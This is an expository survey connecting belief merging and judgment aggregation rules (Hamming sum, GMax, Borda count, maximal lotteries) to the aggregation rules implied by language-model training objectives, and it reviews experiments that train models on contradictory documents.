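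The sum can violate this second reading too. If three experts answer (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), it selects (1,1,1), although all three agree that at least one answer is no. A rule avoids this if it selects only outcomes that at least one source leaves open, whenever the constraint allows such an outcome. Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider such a rule appropriate when doctors propose different treatments, because mixing two treatments may be worse than using either alone.

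The maximum on its own does not satisfy all nine postulates. If one expert answers (1,1,1) and another answers (0,0,0), it selects the six mixed outcomes. If a third expert answers (1,1,0), IC6 requires the rule to select only (1,1,0), because that is the only outcome it selects both for the first two experts and for the third alone. The maximum instead selects five outcomes, all within two steps of every expert. GMax selects only (1,1,0), as IC6 requires.

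The sum is a majority operator and GMax an arbitration operator, but even the sum can reject the outcome that most sources are closer to. In a case that Haret and colleagues construct, three claims must be either all true or all false. One source asserts all three, and two others assert only that the first is false. Those two sources are closer to "all false", but the sum selects "all true", because its total distance from the sources is 2 and that of "all false" is 3. With three such opponents the totals tie, and with four the sum selects "all false". GMax selects "all true" however many opponents there are, because a largest distance of 3 always loses to a largest distance of 1.

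### Seven judges and one law

Now let seven judges decide the contract case. Two judges hold (1,1,1), three hold (1,0,0) and two hold (0,1,0). The table compares the four lawful outcomes:

| Outcome | Two judges at (1,1,1) | Three at (1,0,0) | Two at (0,1,0) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 2 × 0 | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| (1,0,0) | 2 × 2 | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 8 |
| (0,1,0) | 2 × 2 | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 10 |
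| (0,0,0) | 2 × 3 | 3 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 11 |

The judges find an obligation by 5 to 2, a breach by 4 to 3, and no liability by 5 to 2. Proposition-wise majority therefore gives (1,1,0), which is inconsistent. The premise-based procedure gives (1,1,1), so the defendant is liable. Minimizing the total distance gives (1,0,0), an obligation but no breach and no liability.

The reason is the size of the majorities. The forbidden outcome (1,1,0) is one step from every judge's position, so it has the lowest total distance, 7. Reversing one of its verdicts adds the margin by which the majority won, which is 3 for the obligation, 1 for the breach and 3 for liability. Minimizing the sum therefore reverses the verdict with the narrowest majority, the one on breach. In the original case with three judges, every margin is 1, so the judges' own positions tie and a single verdict requires a tie-breaking rule.

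The same seven judges show that these rules violate independence. Suppose the three judges at (1,0,0) change their minds about the obligation and move to (0,0,0). The breach still has the same four supporters, but the majority is now (0,1,0), which is lawful, so the sum selects it. The verdict on the breach has changed from no to yes because opinions about the obligation changed. GMax makes the same switch. Under the maximum, the change instead settles liability, which was open before because (1,1,1) was tied with (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). After the change, (1,1,1) drops out.

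Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017) argue in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* that a good compromise needs this freedom. In their example, six people vote on five claims and on the statement that at least one of the five is false. If everyone accepts that statement, and the first claim has four supporters while the others have five each, the first claim is the natural one to give up. But if the first claim's four supporters accept all five claims and the other two people reject all five, the majority's view is consistent, so there is no reason to override it on the first claim.

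The choice of distance is harder to defend. Duddy and Piggins objected in 2012 that the Hamming distance can count one disagreement twice. Judges at (1,1,1) and (1,0,0) differ on the breach and on liability, but the second difference follows from the first. Duddy and Piggins proposed counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one position into the other. For these two positions, that number is one. For the seven judges, this measure lowers the total to 5 for (1,1,1) and to 6 for (1,0,0), so the defendant becomes liable, as under the premise-based procedure.

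The postulates don't determine which distance to use, because Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that the sum and GMax satisfy all nine with any distance. That includes the *drastic distance*, which is 0 if two outcomes are identical and 1 otherwise. When opinions are complete, both rules with this distance select the permitted position that the most sources hold, which is again (1,0,0).

### Merging and judgment aggregation

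Judgment aggregation needs an agenda, while merging uses everything in the bases. In 2015 Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis compared two ways of getting from the sources' beliefs to answers on an agenda. One merges the bases and then derives the answers. The other derives each source's answers and then aggregates them. Their 2017 chapter summarises the results.

The second route can lose information. Suppose two witnesses state that there was an obligation or a breach, or both, and a third states that there was an obligation or no breach. If the witnesses are asked only whether there was an obligation, none of them has an answer, so there is nothing to aggregate. But their three statements are compatible and together imply that there was an obligation, so by IC2 the merged result includes that conclusion.

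Aggregating answers also makes the result depend on the list of questions. Suppose four sources each hold a different one of the four possible combinations of two propositions, and we ask them whether neither is true, only the first, or only the second. The sources reject each option three to one, which implies that both are true, although three of the four sources reject that too. If we add "both are true" as a fourth option, the majority rejects every possibility, so its answers are inconsistent. Merging with the Hamming sum gives a four-way tie and so no conclusion, with or without the extra question.

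The two routes can give contradictory results, even when the aggregation rule follows every consistent majority. They agree if the agenda lists every possible outcome as a separate question, and each merging rule then corresponds to a judgment aggregation rule. Asking a language model about each proposition is therefore a different test from asking it for an overall account, and a rule that fits the results of one may not fit the other.

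### Impossibility results within merging

Merging escapes the dictatorship theorem for judgments because it gives up independence between propositions. A similar theorem holds for merging if independence applies to pairs of outcomes instead. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez let each source provide more than a belief base, for example a full ranking of outcomes by plausibility. They assume that a source can rank any three outcomes in any way and that the result excludes what every source excludes. They also assume that the choice between two outcomes depends only on how each source compares those two. Under these conditions, some source is a dictator, meaning that the result always implies what that source would conclude alone.

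Rules that add up ranks or take their maximum violate independence, which lets them meet the other conditions without being dictatorial. The theorem does not apply directly to plain belief bases, which mark outcomes only as open or excluded. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove that with two propositions, such bases cannot produce all the rankings the theorem requires.

Haret and colleagues found that the postulates conflict with a natural majority condition from voting theory, which requires the result to include any outcome that is among the best permitted outcomes for more than half of the sources. Suppose the constraint allows only A and B, two sources accept both, and a third accepts only A. The majority condition requires the result to include B, since two of the three sources accept it. But all three accept A, so IC2 requires A alone, and no rule can satisfy both. The conflict arises only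 because some sources are undecided, and IC2 seems better in this case, since choosing A contradicts none of the sources.

### Which rules a source can manipulate

Like premise-based voting, merging can let a source gain by misreporting its beliefs or goals. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, measure this gain in three ways: whether the result is compatible with the source's true base, whether it implies that base, and what share of the selected outcomes the base allows.

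Their main example concerns three friends planning a holiday, which can be long or short and can include the seaside, the mountains, both or neither. Marie would accept staying at home, a short mountain trip, or a long holiday with both destinations. Given her friends' wishes, the Hamming sum produces a tie between staying at home, the short mountain trip and a long seaside holiday, the last of which she does not want. The seaside holiday does well partly because it is only one step from the long holiday with both. If Marie pretends she would reject that long holiday, the seaside holiday is two steps from her nearest acceptable option and drops out of the tie, so she gains by appearing less flexible than she is.

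This trick works only if the source leaves several outcomes open. Everaere and colleagues prove that when distances are summed, a source with a complete opinion cannot gain by lying, whichever distance is used. With the drastic distance, no source can gain by lying on any of the three measures.

GMax with the Hamming distance is much easier to exploit, even with two complete opinions and no constraint. Suppose one expert believes (0,0,1) and another reports (1,1,1). If the first expert reports honestly, the result is the midpoints (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), which exclude that expert's view. If the first expert exaggerates by reporting (0,0,0), all six mixed outcomes tie, including (0,0,1). A web publisher could therefore influence a system that behaves like GMax by making a more extreme claim. Publishing more copies would work better against a system that behaves like the sum, unless the system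 recognises them as duplicates.

These reassuring results for the sum and the drastic distance hold only if a source does not value near misses. A source that also prefers results closer to its true position in Hamming distance can sometimes gain by lying under the drastic distance, the Hamming sum or GMax, even when every source has a complete opinion.

### Observable signatures

Three profiles separate most of the rules. The first two are the three-expert and seven-judge profiles. The third has no constraint, and its three sources each deny a different claim.

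| Rule | Two at (1,1,1), one at (0,0,0) | Seven judges | (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition-wise majority | (1,1,1) | (1,1,0), inconsistent | (1,1,1) |
| Premise-based | same as majority | (1,1,1) | same as majority |
| Most common position (drastic distance) | (1,1,1) | (1,0,0) | any of the three |
| Hamming sum | (1,1,1) | (1,0,0) | (1,1,1) |
| Maximum | any mixed outcome | (1,1,1), (1,0,0) or (0,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
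| GMax | any with two yeses | (1,0,0) | (1,1,1) |

When the sources have complete opinions and no constraint links the questions, the Hamming sum gives the same result as proposition-wise majority, so only linked questions can show whether a model uses it. The seven judges' profile is one such test. If a model gives (1,0,0), a useful follow-up is to move one judge from (1,0,0) to (0,1,0). The majority for the obligation is then the narrowest, so the sum switches to (0,1,0), while the premise-based verdict remains "liable".

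The maximum and GMax can be identified by how little their results depend on the number of experts holding each position. When some experts are at (1,1,1) and the rest at (0,0,0), the maximum returns the same six outcomes however many experts are on each side. GMax switches from outcomes with two yeses to outcomes with one when the majority shifts from (1,1,1) to (0,0,0), but its result does not change when the majority grows.

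Tied outcomes complicate all these tests because the rules do not specify how to choose among them. A model that always gives (1,1,0) to the three experts' questions fits GMax as well as one that varies among the three outcomes with two yeses. Mixed answers alone do not show that a model is compromising. A model that answers each question separately, saying yes with probability 2/3 to match the experts' support, gives a mixed combination in two-thirds of runs. It also gives (1,1,1) in about 30 percent of runs, which should never happen under GMax.

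## What the training objectives imply

A language model's training objective can imply an aggregation rule, even though developers do not usually choose one. A training objective scores a model's outputs, and for the common objectives it is possible to work out which model would score best. If that ideal model combines its sources by a recognisable rule, a well-trained real model may come close to following that rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) therefore describes loss functions (objectives that training minimises) as implicit aggregation rules. Pretraining and preference fine-tuning have different objectives, which imply different rules.

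### Pretraining as linear pooling

The loss in pretraining is the *cross-entropy*. At each position in the training text, it takes the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and it averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Consider a single context, and suppose that "liable" follows it in a share d of cases and "not liable" in the rest. If the model gives "liable" the probability f, its average loss in this context is

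−d log f − (1 − d) log(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is −d/f + (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is zero only when f = d. The ideal model therefore gives "liable" a probability equal to its frequency after that context in the training text. The same holds for any number of continuations.

The training text comes from many sources, so this frequency is itself an average. For a context x and a continuation y, summing over the sources s,

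P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) · P(y | x, s).

This is a linear pool in which each source s has weight P(s | x), the probability that s wrote the text given the context so far, x. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to the source's share of the training text multiplied by the probability that the source would produce x.

Under linear pooling, cues in the prompt, such as its wording or layout, can therefore change the answer. In the Wikipedia contradiction about François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a prose passage dates his duchy to 1515 and a table dates it to 1492. Suppose that prose giving 1515 makes up 80 percent of the relevant training text and tables giving 1492 make up 20 percent. If a question is equally likely to appear in both kinds of text, the ideal model answers 1515 with a probability of 80 percent. If the user instead lays out the question as a table row, and this layout is nine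 times as likely in the tables as in the prose, the weights become proportional to 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 9, or 31 and 69 percent. The model then answers 1492 with a probability of 69 percent.

The training objective weights a source by how much text it contributes, regardless of its reliability. If nine websites copy a page, its claim gets ten times its original weight. Training should therefore produce a repetition bias, in which the model shifts towards a claim because its text appears more often.

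The weights also change while the model writes, because each new word becomes part of the context. Suppose a model has learned the three judges' opinions in the contract case, with equal weights. Once it has written that there was an obligation, Judge 3's weight drops to zero and Judges 1 and 2 have half each. If it then writes that there was a breach, only Judge 1 remains, and the reply must end with liability. Each complete reply therefore matches a single judge's opinion.

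### Low temperature as a vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model can outperform every expert whose work it imitates. In their theory, each training example comes from one of several experts, picked at random with equal probability, so the ideal model is the unweighted average of the experts. At temperature 1, its expected performance is the average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best one. A lower temperature can change this by moving probability towards the leading answer. The table shows the effect on three answers:

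| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 21% | under 1% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperatures close to zero, the plurality answer always wins, even though 60 percent of the support is for the other two.

Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote among the experts, but the rule selects the answer with the highest average probability. That is equivalent to a vote only when each expert always gives the same answer, and even then a plurality is enough to win. Suppose two chess players each find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise make a blunder, a different one for each player. A vote between their most frequent moves would be a tie between the two blunders. Averaging their probabilities gives the best move 40 percent and each blunder 30 percent, so a model at low temperature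 plays the best move.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small language models on the moves of chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each model's data to players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500, above every player in their training data. The 1000 model's moves matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, 22.6 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6 percent at 0.001. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions.

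The 1500 model did not surpass the best players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in that data. This fits the theory, because voting cancels errors only if the experts make different ones. If most sources share an error, a lower temperature makes the model repeat it more often. The experiment measured playing strength and did not compare the model's moves with a tally of the players' moves, so it supports the predicted benefit of voting more directly than it supports the claim that the model votes.

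### Decoding one token at a time

Software applies the temperature to each token separately, so the plurality answer does not always win. Suppose the ideal model gives Boston 45 percent, New York 30 percent and New Orleans 25 percent, and each word is one token. The first word is then "New" with a probability of 55 percent. *Greedy decoding*, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, always takes the most probable next token. It picks "New" and then "York", which is more probable than "Orleans", so the answer is New York even though Boston has one and a half times its support.

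The effect also appears at moderate temperatures. If the software applied a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers, Boston would get 57 percent and New York 25. Applying it token by token gives Boston 40 percent and New York 35.

The most probable answer can also lose under greedy decoding if its probability is split among different wordings. Suppose a model gives 30 percent probability to replies that begin "1515", 30 percent to replies that begin "In 1515", and 40 percent to replies that begin "1492". Greedy decoding returns 1492, even though 1515 has 60 percent in total. Experimenters can avoid both problems by giving each option a single-letter label, or by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer.

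In longer replies, greedy decoding chooses each finding using only the sources that agree with the findings already stated. In the contract case, two of the seven judges hold (1,1,1), three hold (1,0,0) and two hold (0,1,0). Suppose the ideal model has learned their opinions with equal weights and states its findings in the order obligation, breach, liability. Its first finding is that there was an obligation, as five of the seven judges hold. The other two judges now have no weight, and three of the remaining five find no breach, so the reply gives no breach and no liability. A rule that followed the majority of all seven judges on each question in the same order would find a breach by 4 to 3, and therefore liability. The greedy reply is consistent whenever every source is, because at least one source holds that same combination of views.

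### Preference fine-tuning and the Borda count

In preference fine-tuning, developers fit a reward model to annotators' choices between pairs of answers. The reward model receives the prompt and the answers but no information about who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context* and proves that the standard method, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another, ranks answers by their Borda count. One answer scores higher than another exactly when it wins a larger share of its comparisons, averaged over all the alternatives.

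The theorem assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and that the reward model can give any score to any answer. Let p(a, c) be the share of annotators who prefer a to c. When the loss is at its minimum, the scores r satisfy, for every answer a,

Σ 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(c))) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is its actual number of wins. Now suppose a has more actual wins than b but a score no higher than b's. The formula then predicts that a does no better than b against any third answer and wins at most half of its comparisons with b. The predicted total for a cannot exceed the total for b, which contradicts the equation.

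*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with five people who rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If each colour gets a point whenever a person ranks it above another colour, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best.

Solving the equations for this example gives scores of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The predicted shares differ from the actual ones:

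| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blue preferred to red | 60% | 42% |
| Red preferred to green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue preferred to green | 60% | 78% |

The scores reproduce each colour's total number of wins, but they reverse the majority between red and blue.

This outcome depends on green, which nobody ranks first. If green is not an option, blue beats red by 3 to 2. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced both outcomes by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The model almost always answered red when given all three colours and blue when given only red and blue. The experiment confirms the theorem under favourable conditions, with one prompt, at most three answers and evenly sampled pairs.

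Developers often have annotators compare answers that the model wrote, so some pairs come up much more often than others, which can change the winner. If annotators see the red–blue pair more than twice as often as each pair with green, the corresponding equations put blue ahead. The aggregation rule therefore depends on which comparisons the developer collects.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of blue's three supporters falsely claim to prefer green to red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins with 6.

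Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Omitting the grants benefits most users slightly and harms a minority severely, but the reward model learns to favor answers that omit them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They construct two populations that both split evenly between two answers, although the first answer has the higher average benefit in one population and the second has it in the other. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when disagreement is random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The standard method is therefore easier to justify for noisy judgments of quality than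 for conflicts of values.

Comparisons also do not always determine the plurality winner. If one annotator ranks three answers b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b, they split evenly on every pair. The same happens with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, but the first choices are then a and c instead of b and c. Among rules that give points for each position in a ranking, only the Borda count and its rescaled versions depend on the pairwise results alone. Rules that don't give points by position can also use these results. Copeland's rule, for example, counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority. The Borda result therefore comes from the Bradley-Terry method, not from the use of comparisons itself.

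Evidence from realistic data is less direct. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4 percent of pairs, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1 percent for the model trained on both. A Borda count could produce this intermediate result, but so could many other ways of combining the two standards.

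### From rewards to a geometric pool

In the next step, developers train the language model on its expected reward minus a penalty, usually β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting model. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π₀ is the starting model and r the reward, the best solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

To see why, call this solution π*. Written in terms of π*, the objective is a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero only when the two are equal. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, identify the formula for π* as a geometric pool of the starting model and a distribution based on the rewards.

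The same formula applies when a developer learns a separate reward for each of several groups and trains on a weighted sum of those rewards, with weights that add up to one. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the final model is the weighted geometric pool of the models that training on each group's reward alone would produce.

Geometric pooling favours answers that every group finds tolerable. Suppose the first group's model assigns probabilities of 90, 1 and 9 percent to answers X, Y and Z, and the second group's model assigns 1, 90 and 9 percent. A linear pool leaves Z at 9 percent, but a geometric pool raises it to 32 percent, close to the 34 percent each for X and Y. A model that learned from the two groups' writing could therefore treat the same disagreement differently from a model that learned from their separate rewards.

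If the developer instead fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, the Borda count has already combined the groups' preferences before this stage. Suppose the starting model gives the three colours equal probabilities and the scores come from the five-person example. With β at 1, the final model answers red 51 percent of the time, blue 38 percent and green 11 percent. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty, and the model then answers red about 95 percent of the time. A weak penalty has much the same effect as a low sampling temperature, but here it increases the lead of red, which most people rank below blue.

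### How GRPO differs

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun analysed the points at which this training no longer changes the model. There, GRPO's penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two models swapped. If A(y) is the expected advantage of answer y, the result is

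π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

which is not a geometric pool.

With groups of two, the better answer always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference in reward, so only the order of the rewards matters, as in a majority vote between two options. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first earns the higher reward in 70 percent of comparisons. At β = 0.04, the default in a widely used software library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, the formula gives the first answer a probability of at least 90 percent from any nonzero starting probability. In very large groups, this minimum for two-answer questions no longer depends on the margin between the answers. Using the ordinary KL penalty and dropping the division by the standard deviation would restore the geometric pool.

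Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much each group of users influences training. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) considers pass-or-fail rewards. If a share ρ of the answers passes by a group's standards, that group's influence is proportional to √(ρ(1 − ρ)). A group with a pass rate of 50 percent therefore has about 1.7 times the influence of a group with a pass rate of 10 or 90 percent, even if both supply the same amount of data. To correct this, the paper compares each answer's reward with past rewards for the same preference group.

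Sometimes there is no objective from which to derive a rule. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in the sample, such as the share of them it beats, GRPO's updates need not follow the gradient of any objective, so the final model may not maximise any quantity.

### When majorities contradict one another

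Changing the reward formula would not solve majority cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, if there are no ties, a reward model can reproduce every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycle. This is because scores cannot form a cycle. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then C cannot score higher than A. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6 percent of the draws produced a cycle.

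In their model, each annotator ranks the answers by drawing them one after another, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights that are higher for better answers. If there are at least three annotators and the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability that no cycle exists falls exponentially as the number of answers grows, so cycles become almost certain. The probability of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers roughly halve it.

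These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model fixes the number of annotators while the number of answers grows without limit, and it limits the weights so that no answer can be vastly better than the rest. If the number of annotators grows instead of the number of answers, and every answer has a different weight, the higher-weighted answer in each pair eventually wins the majority vote, so the cycles disappear and a Condorcet winner exists. Most elections in Boehmer and Schaar's collection of real rankings had a Condorcet winner. The theorems show that a reward model can fail on a vast set of comparable answers, but not that it usually fails on people's preferences about a handful of answers.

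### Maximal lotteries and Nash-based training

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose that training should aim for a *maximal lottery*. This is a probability distribution over answers such that, if one answer is drawn from it and another from any rival distribution, the expected majority margin never favours the rival. If a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. Otherwise it normally spreads the probability over several answers.

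*Nash learning from human feedback*, a method introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, can produce such a lottery. It replaces the reward model with a model that predicts which of two answers people would choose. The language model then learns to win these comparisons against the strongest possible opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the ideal result is a maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random. In their colour experiments, a model trained with a method of this kind almost always answered blue, whether or not green was an option. When three equally large groups held rankings that formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while a model trained the standard way answered only green.

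This variety does not mean that answers appear in proportion to their support. Suppose nine annotators rank three answers from best to worst. Four rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. The majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B by 7 to 2, B beating C by 6 to 3, and C beating A by 5 to 4.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 44% | 22% | 33% |
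| Borda points | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Probability in the maximal lottery | 33% | 11% | 56% |

In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B by a large margin, so C is the most common answer, even though A has more first choices and more Borda points.

Nash-based training, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, that answer is the Condorcet winner and the ideal model always gives it. A maximal lottery is therefore the same as majority rule for two-sided political questions.

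Changing the game's payoffs does not remove this limit. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the developer transforms the predicted preferences before using them as payoffs. With many transformations, the model still selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. But no smooth transformation can guarantee that the final model matches a chosen target distribution, such as one that reflects the diversity of people's preferences. This holds even if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

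If there is no Condorcet winner, the natural requirement is to stay within the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it by majority. Shi and colleagues show that training with continuous payoffs can guarantee this only if the payoffs treat the two players symmetrically. With untransformed preferences, this means the predicted probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A must add up to one. Several preference models in practical use do not ensure this, so training with them may favor answers outside the Smith set.

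### What the proofs leave to experiments

All these results assume full optimisation. The pretraining result also assumes that the model can match the frequencies in every context, but most contexts are unique. Zhang and colleagues could not measure the diversity of moves in most chess positions after about move 16, because each appeared only once in their data. A new context has no frequency to match, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. The model uses the same parameters for all contexts, so what it learned about one question can affect its answer to another. Experiments have to establish when real models depart from the frequencies in their training data.

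Preference fine-tuning adds assumptions about the annotators. They compare only a tiny share of the possible answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, and outsiders rarely know how the developer sampled the pairs. The results on Nash-based training and majority cycles also mostly concern the limit in which β approaches zero. In practice β is above zero and the starting model keeps some influence, which makes it hard to separate the annotators' preferences from the pretraining data. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 40 percent and its only rival with 60 percent, but the first answer's reward is 0.3 higher. Training with β at 1 raises the first answer's probability only to 47 percent, while β at 0.1 raises it to 93 percent.

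None of the proofs determines how a model should combine documents in its prompt. The linear pool averages over the sources of the training text, whereas documents in the prompt are part of the context. The pretraining objective implies only that the ideal model continues the prompt as writers of similar texts would have. If those writers usually sided with an official report against two blogs, the model will too, and if they usually reported both sides, it will do that instead.

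## Experiments that train models on contradictory documents

If pretraining works as a linear pool, a model should output each claim about as often as the claim appears in its training text. Researchers can test this by controlling how many documents support each claim. Most experiments use fictional people and places, so that the model has learned nothing about them beforehand.

### Do models match the frequencies?

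The simplest test uses one document for each side. *Where Knowledge Collides* further trained four existing models on short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. After training, all four models gave the two versions about equal average probabilities: 43 and 41 percent for GPT-2 XL, and 40 and 40, 34 and 35, and 37 and 37 percent for the other three.

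Equal averages are weak evidence for frequency matching, because they would also appear if a model settled on one version for each person at random. The rankings are more informative. Either version was among a model's two most probable answers in 74 to 89 percent of runs, so the models had usually kept both. When the researchers asked about each person in five different wordings, the leading answer switched between the versions for 49 percent of people in GPT-2 XL and for 65 to 69 percent in the other models. At low temperature, therefore, whether a model repeats one document or the other often depends on how the question is worded.

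In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more sources. They simulated experts who each know a fixed share of the facts about a fictional world and make random mistakes about the rest, then fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on 10 million paragraphs by these experts. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert, as frequency matching predicts. With greedy decoding, it got over 80 percent of the facts right after training on 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent. On a typical fact, about 20 experts are right and the other 80 make scattered mistakes. The model's answers therefore fit a plurality rule, since no answer has a majority.

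A model can favour the truth even when most experts share a mistake, if those who know the truth write more. Suppose ten specialists know the answer and ninety other people hold the same false belief. Under frequency matching, the model favours the truth only if each specialist writes more than nine times as much about the question as each of the others. Abreu and colleagues tested such specialisation with experts who knew only 1 or 10 percent of all facts but wrote more about the subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about other subjects. The model could be accurate without identifying the competent experts because they supplied more of the text.

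### Measuring a preference for the correct answer

Under frequency matching, a correct and an incorrect solution that each appear in one document should also be equally probable. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appears once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the training text, the errors are random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, they are *coherent*, meaning that the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type use the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

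The usual measure is *pair accuracy*, the share of problems on which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one incorrect solution. This measure is misleading when the errors vary. Suppose the training documents give the correct solution to a problem half the time and split the other half evenly among twelve wrong solutions. A model that only matches these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one about 4 percent, so its pair accuracy is perfect.

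Krestnikov instead calculates the *correct share*:

P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)),

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that matches frequencies has a correct share of exactly 50 percent, however it divides the other half among the wrong solutions. The last column below uses only problems whose correct and incorrect solutions have the same length, because shorter texts tend to be more probable.

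| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the model prefers correct solutions to random errors by 9 points, not the 37 that pair accuracy suggests. On a second set of problems, the correct share was almost the same, at 59.4 percent, and the preference was already present at 12 million parameters.

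The smallest models have not learned the mathematics well, so they give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. Their very low shares therefore do not mean that they prefer errors. In a related arithmetic test with no errors in the training text, the correct share should have been 100 percent, but it was 99.7 percent for the largest model and 64.1 percent for the smallest. The small models could have a weak preference for correct solutions that this measure does not show.

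A linear pool would give a correct share of 59 percent if each correct solution had 1.4 times the weight of an incorrect one. Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models with one, two or four different random errors per problem. Frequency matching predicts correct shares of 50, 33 and 20 percent, and the models reached 56, 45 and 36 percent. These results correspond to weights of about 1.3, 1.6 and 2.3. On problems whose solutions all have the same length, the weights were about 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8. The advantage of correct solutions did not shrink as errors became more common, but with two or four errors per problem, the incorrect solutions together were still more probable than the correct one.

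### Errors that follow a rule

The main coherent rules removed this advantage. The correct share stayed near 50 percent at every model size, up to 3.08 billion parameters. A consistent falsehood also did as well as the truth in ordinary prose. When Krestnikov replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan", models preferred the true paragraph in 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

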